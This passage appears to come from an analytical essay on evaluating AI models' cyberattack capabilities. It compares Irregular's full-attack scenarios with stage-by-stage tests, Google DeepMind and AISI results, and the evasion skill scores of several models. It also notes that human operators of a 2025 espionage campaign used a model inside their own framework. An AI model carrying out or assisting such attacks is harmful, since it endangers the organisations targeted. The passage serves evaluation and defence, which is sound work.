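A model can fail the scenarios because it has trouble connecting the stages, or because the risks of failing at each stage add up over a long attack. Irregular attributes GPT-5.2-Codex's failures to difficulty ordering and adapting techniques rather than a lack of them, but doesn't report how many failures were of each kind. An evaluator could separate the two explanations by starting the model at each stage with correct results from the earlier ones. If the product of those success rates is much higher than the model's success rate on the complete attack, the model probably has trouble connecting the stages.

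GPT-6 Astra's results also show that a model's weakest skill may not be its bottleneck. Evasion was the weakest skill for all three models, but Irregular found that scenario success more than doubled between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra while evasion barely changed. Evasion evidently wasn't what stopped GPT-5.6 Sol in many of the scenarios, though it could still be the limiting skill against a real company with an alert security team.

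Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) describes Irregular as working closely with OpenAI, Anthropic and governments. Irregular sells evaluations, so it has a commercial reason to argue that simple tests are no longer enough. It keeps the scenarios private so that models can't learn the answers, which also prevents outsiders from checking them.

Google DeepMind's results seem to support Irregular. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard single-skill challenges but none of 13 new ones that simulate complete attacks. This isn't independent confirmation, because Google DeepMind developed both sets with the same outside company. Google also tested its own model, and its employees supplied the cost estimates. AISI's cyber ranges are better evidence because AISI, a government body, found a similar gap with its own tests.

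Results on complete attacks should count for more than stage-by-stage tests when judging whether an AI system could carry out an attack alone. Stage-by-stage tests are more useful to a defender deciding what to protect, because a failed run of a whole attack may not show which stages have become easier. They also matter when the attacker can provide the coordination that the model can't. A model that solves hard single tasks but can't complete an attack could give a lot of help to a skilled group that builds its own framework, as the operators of the 2025 espionage campaign did, but would probably give a novice much less.
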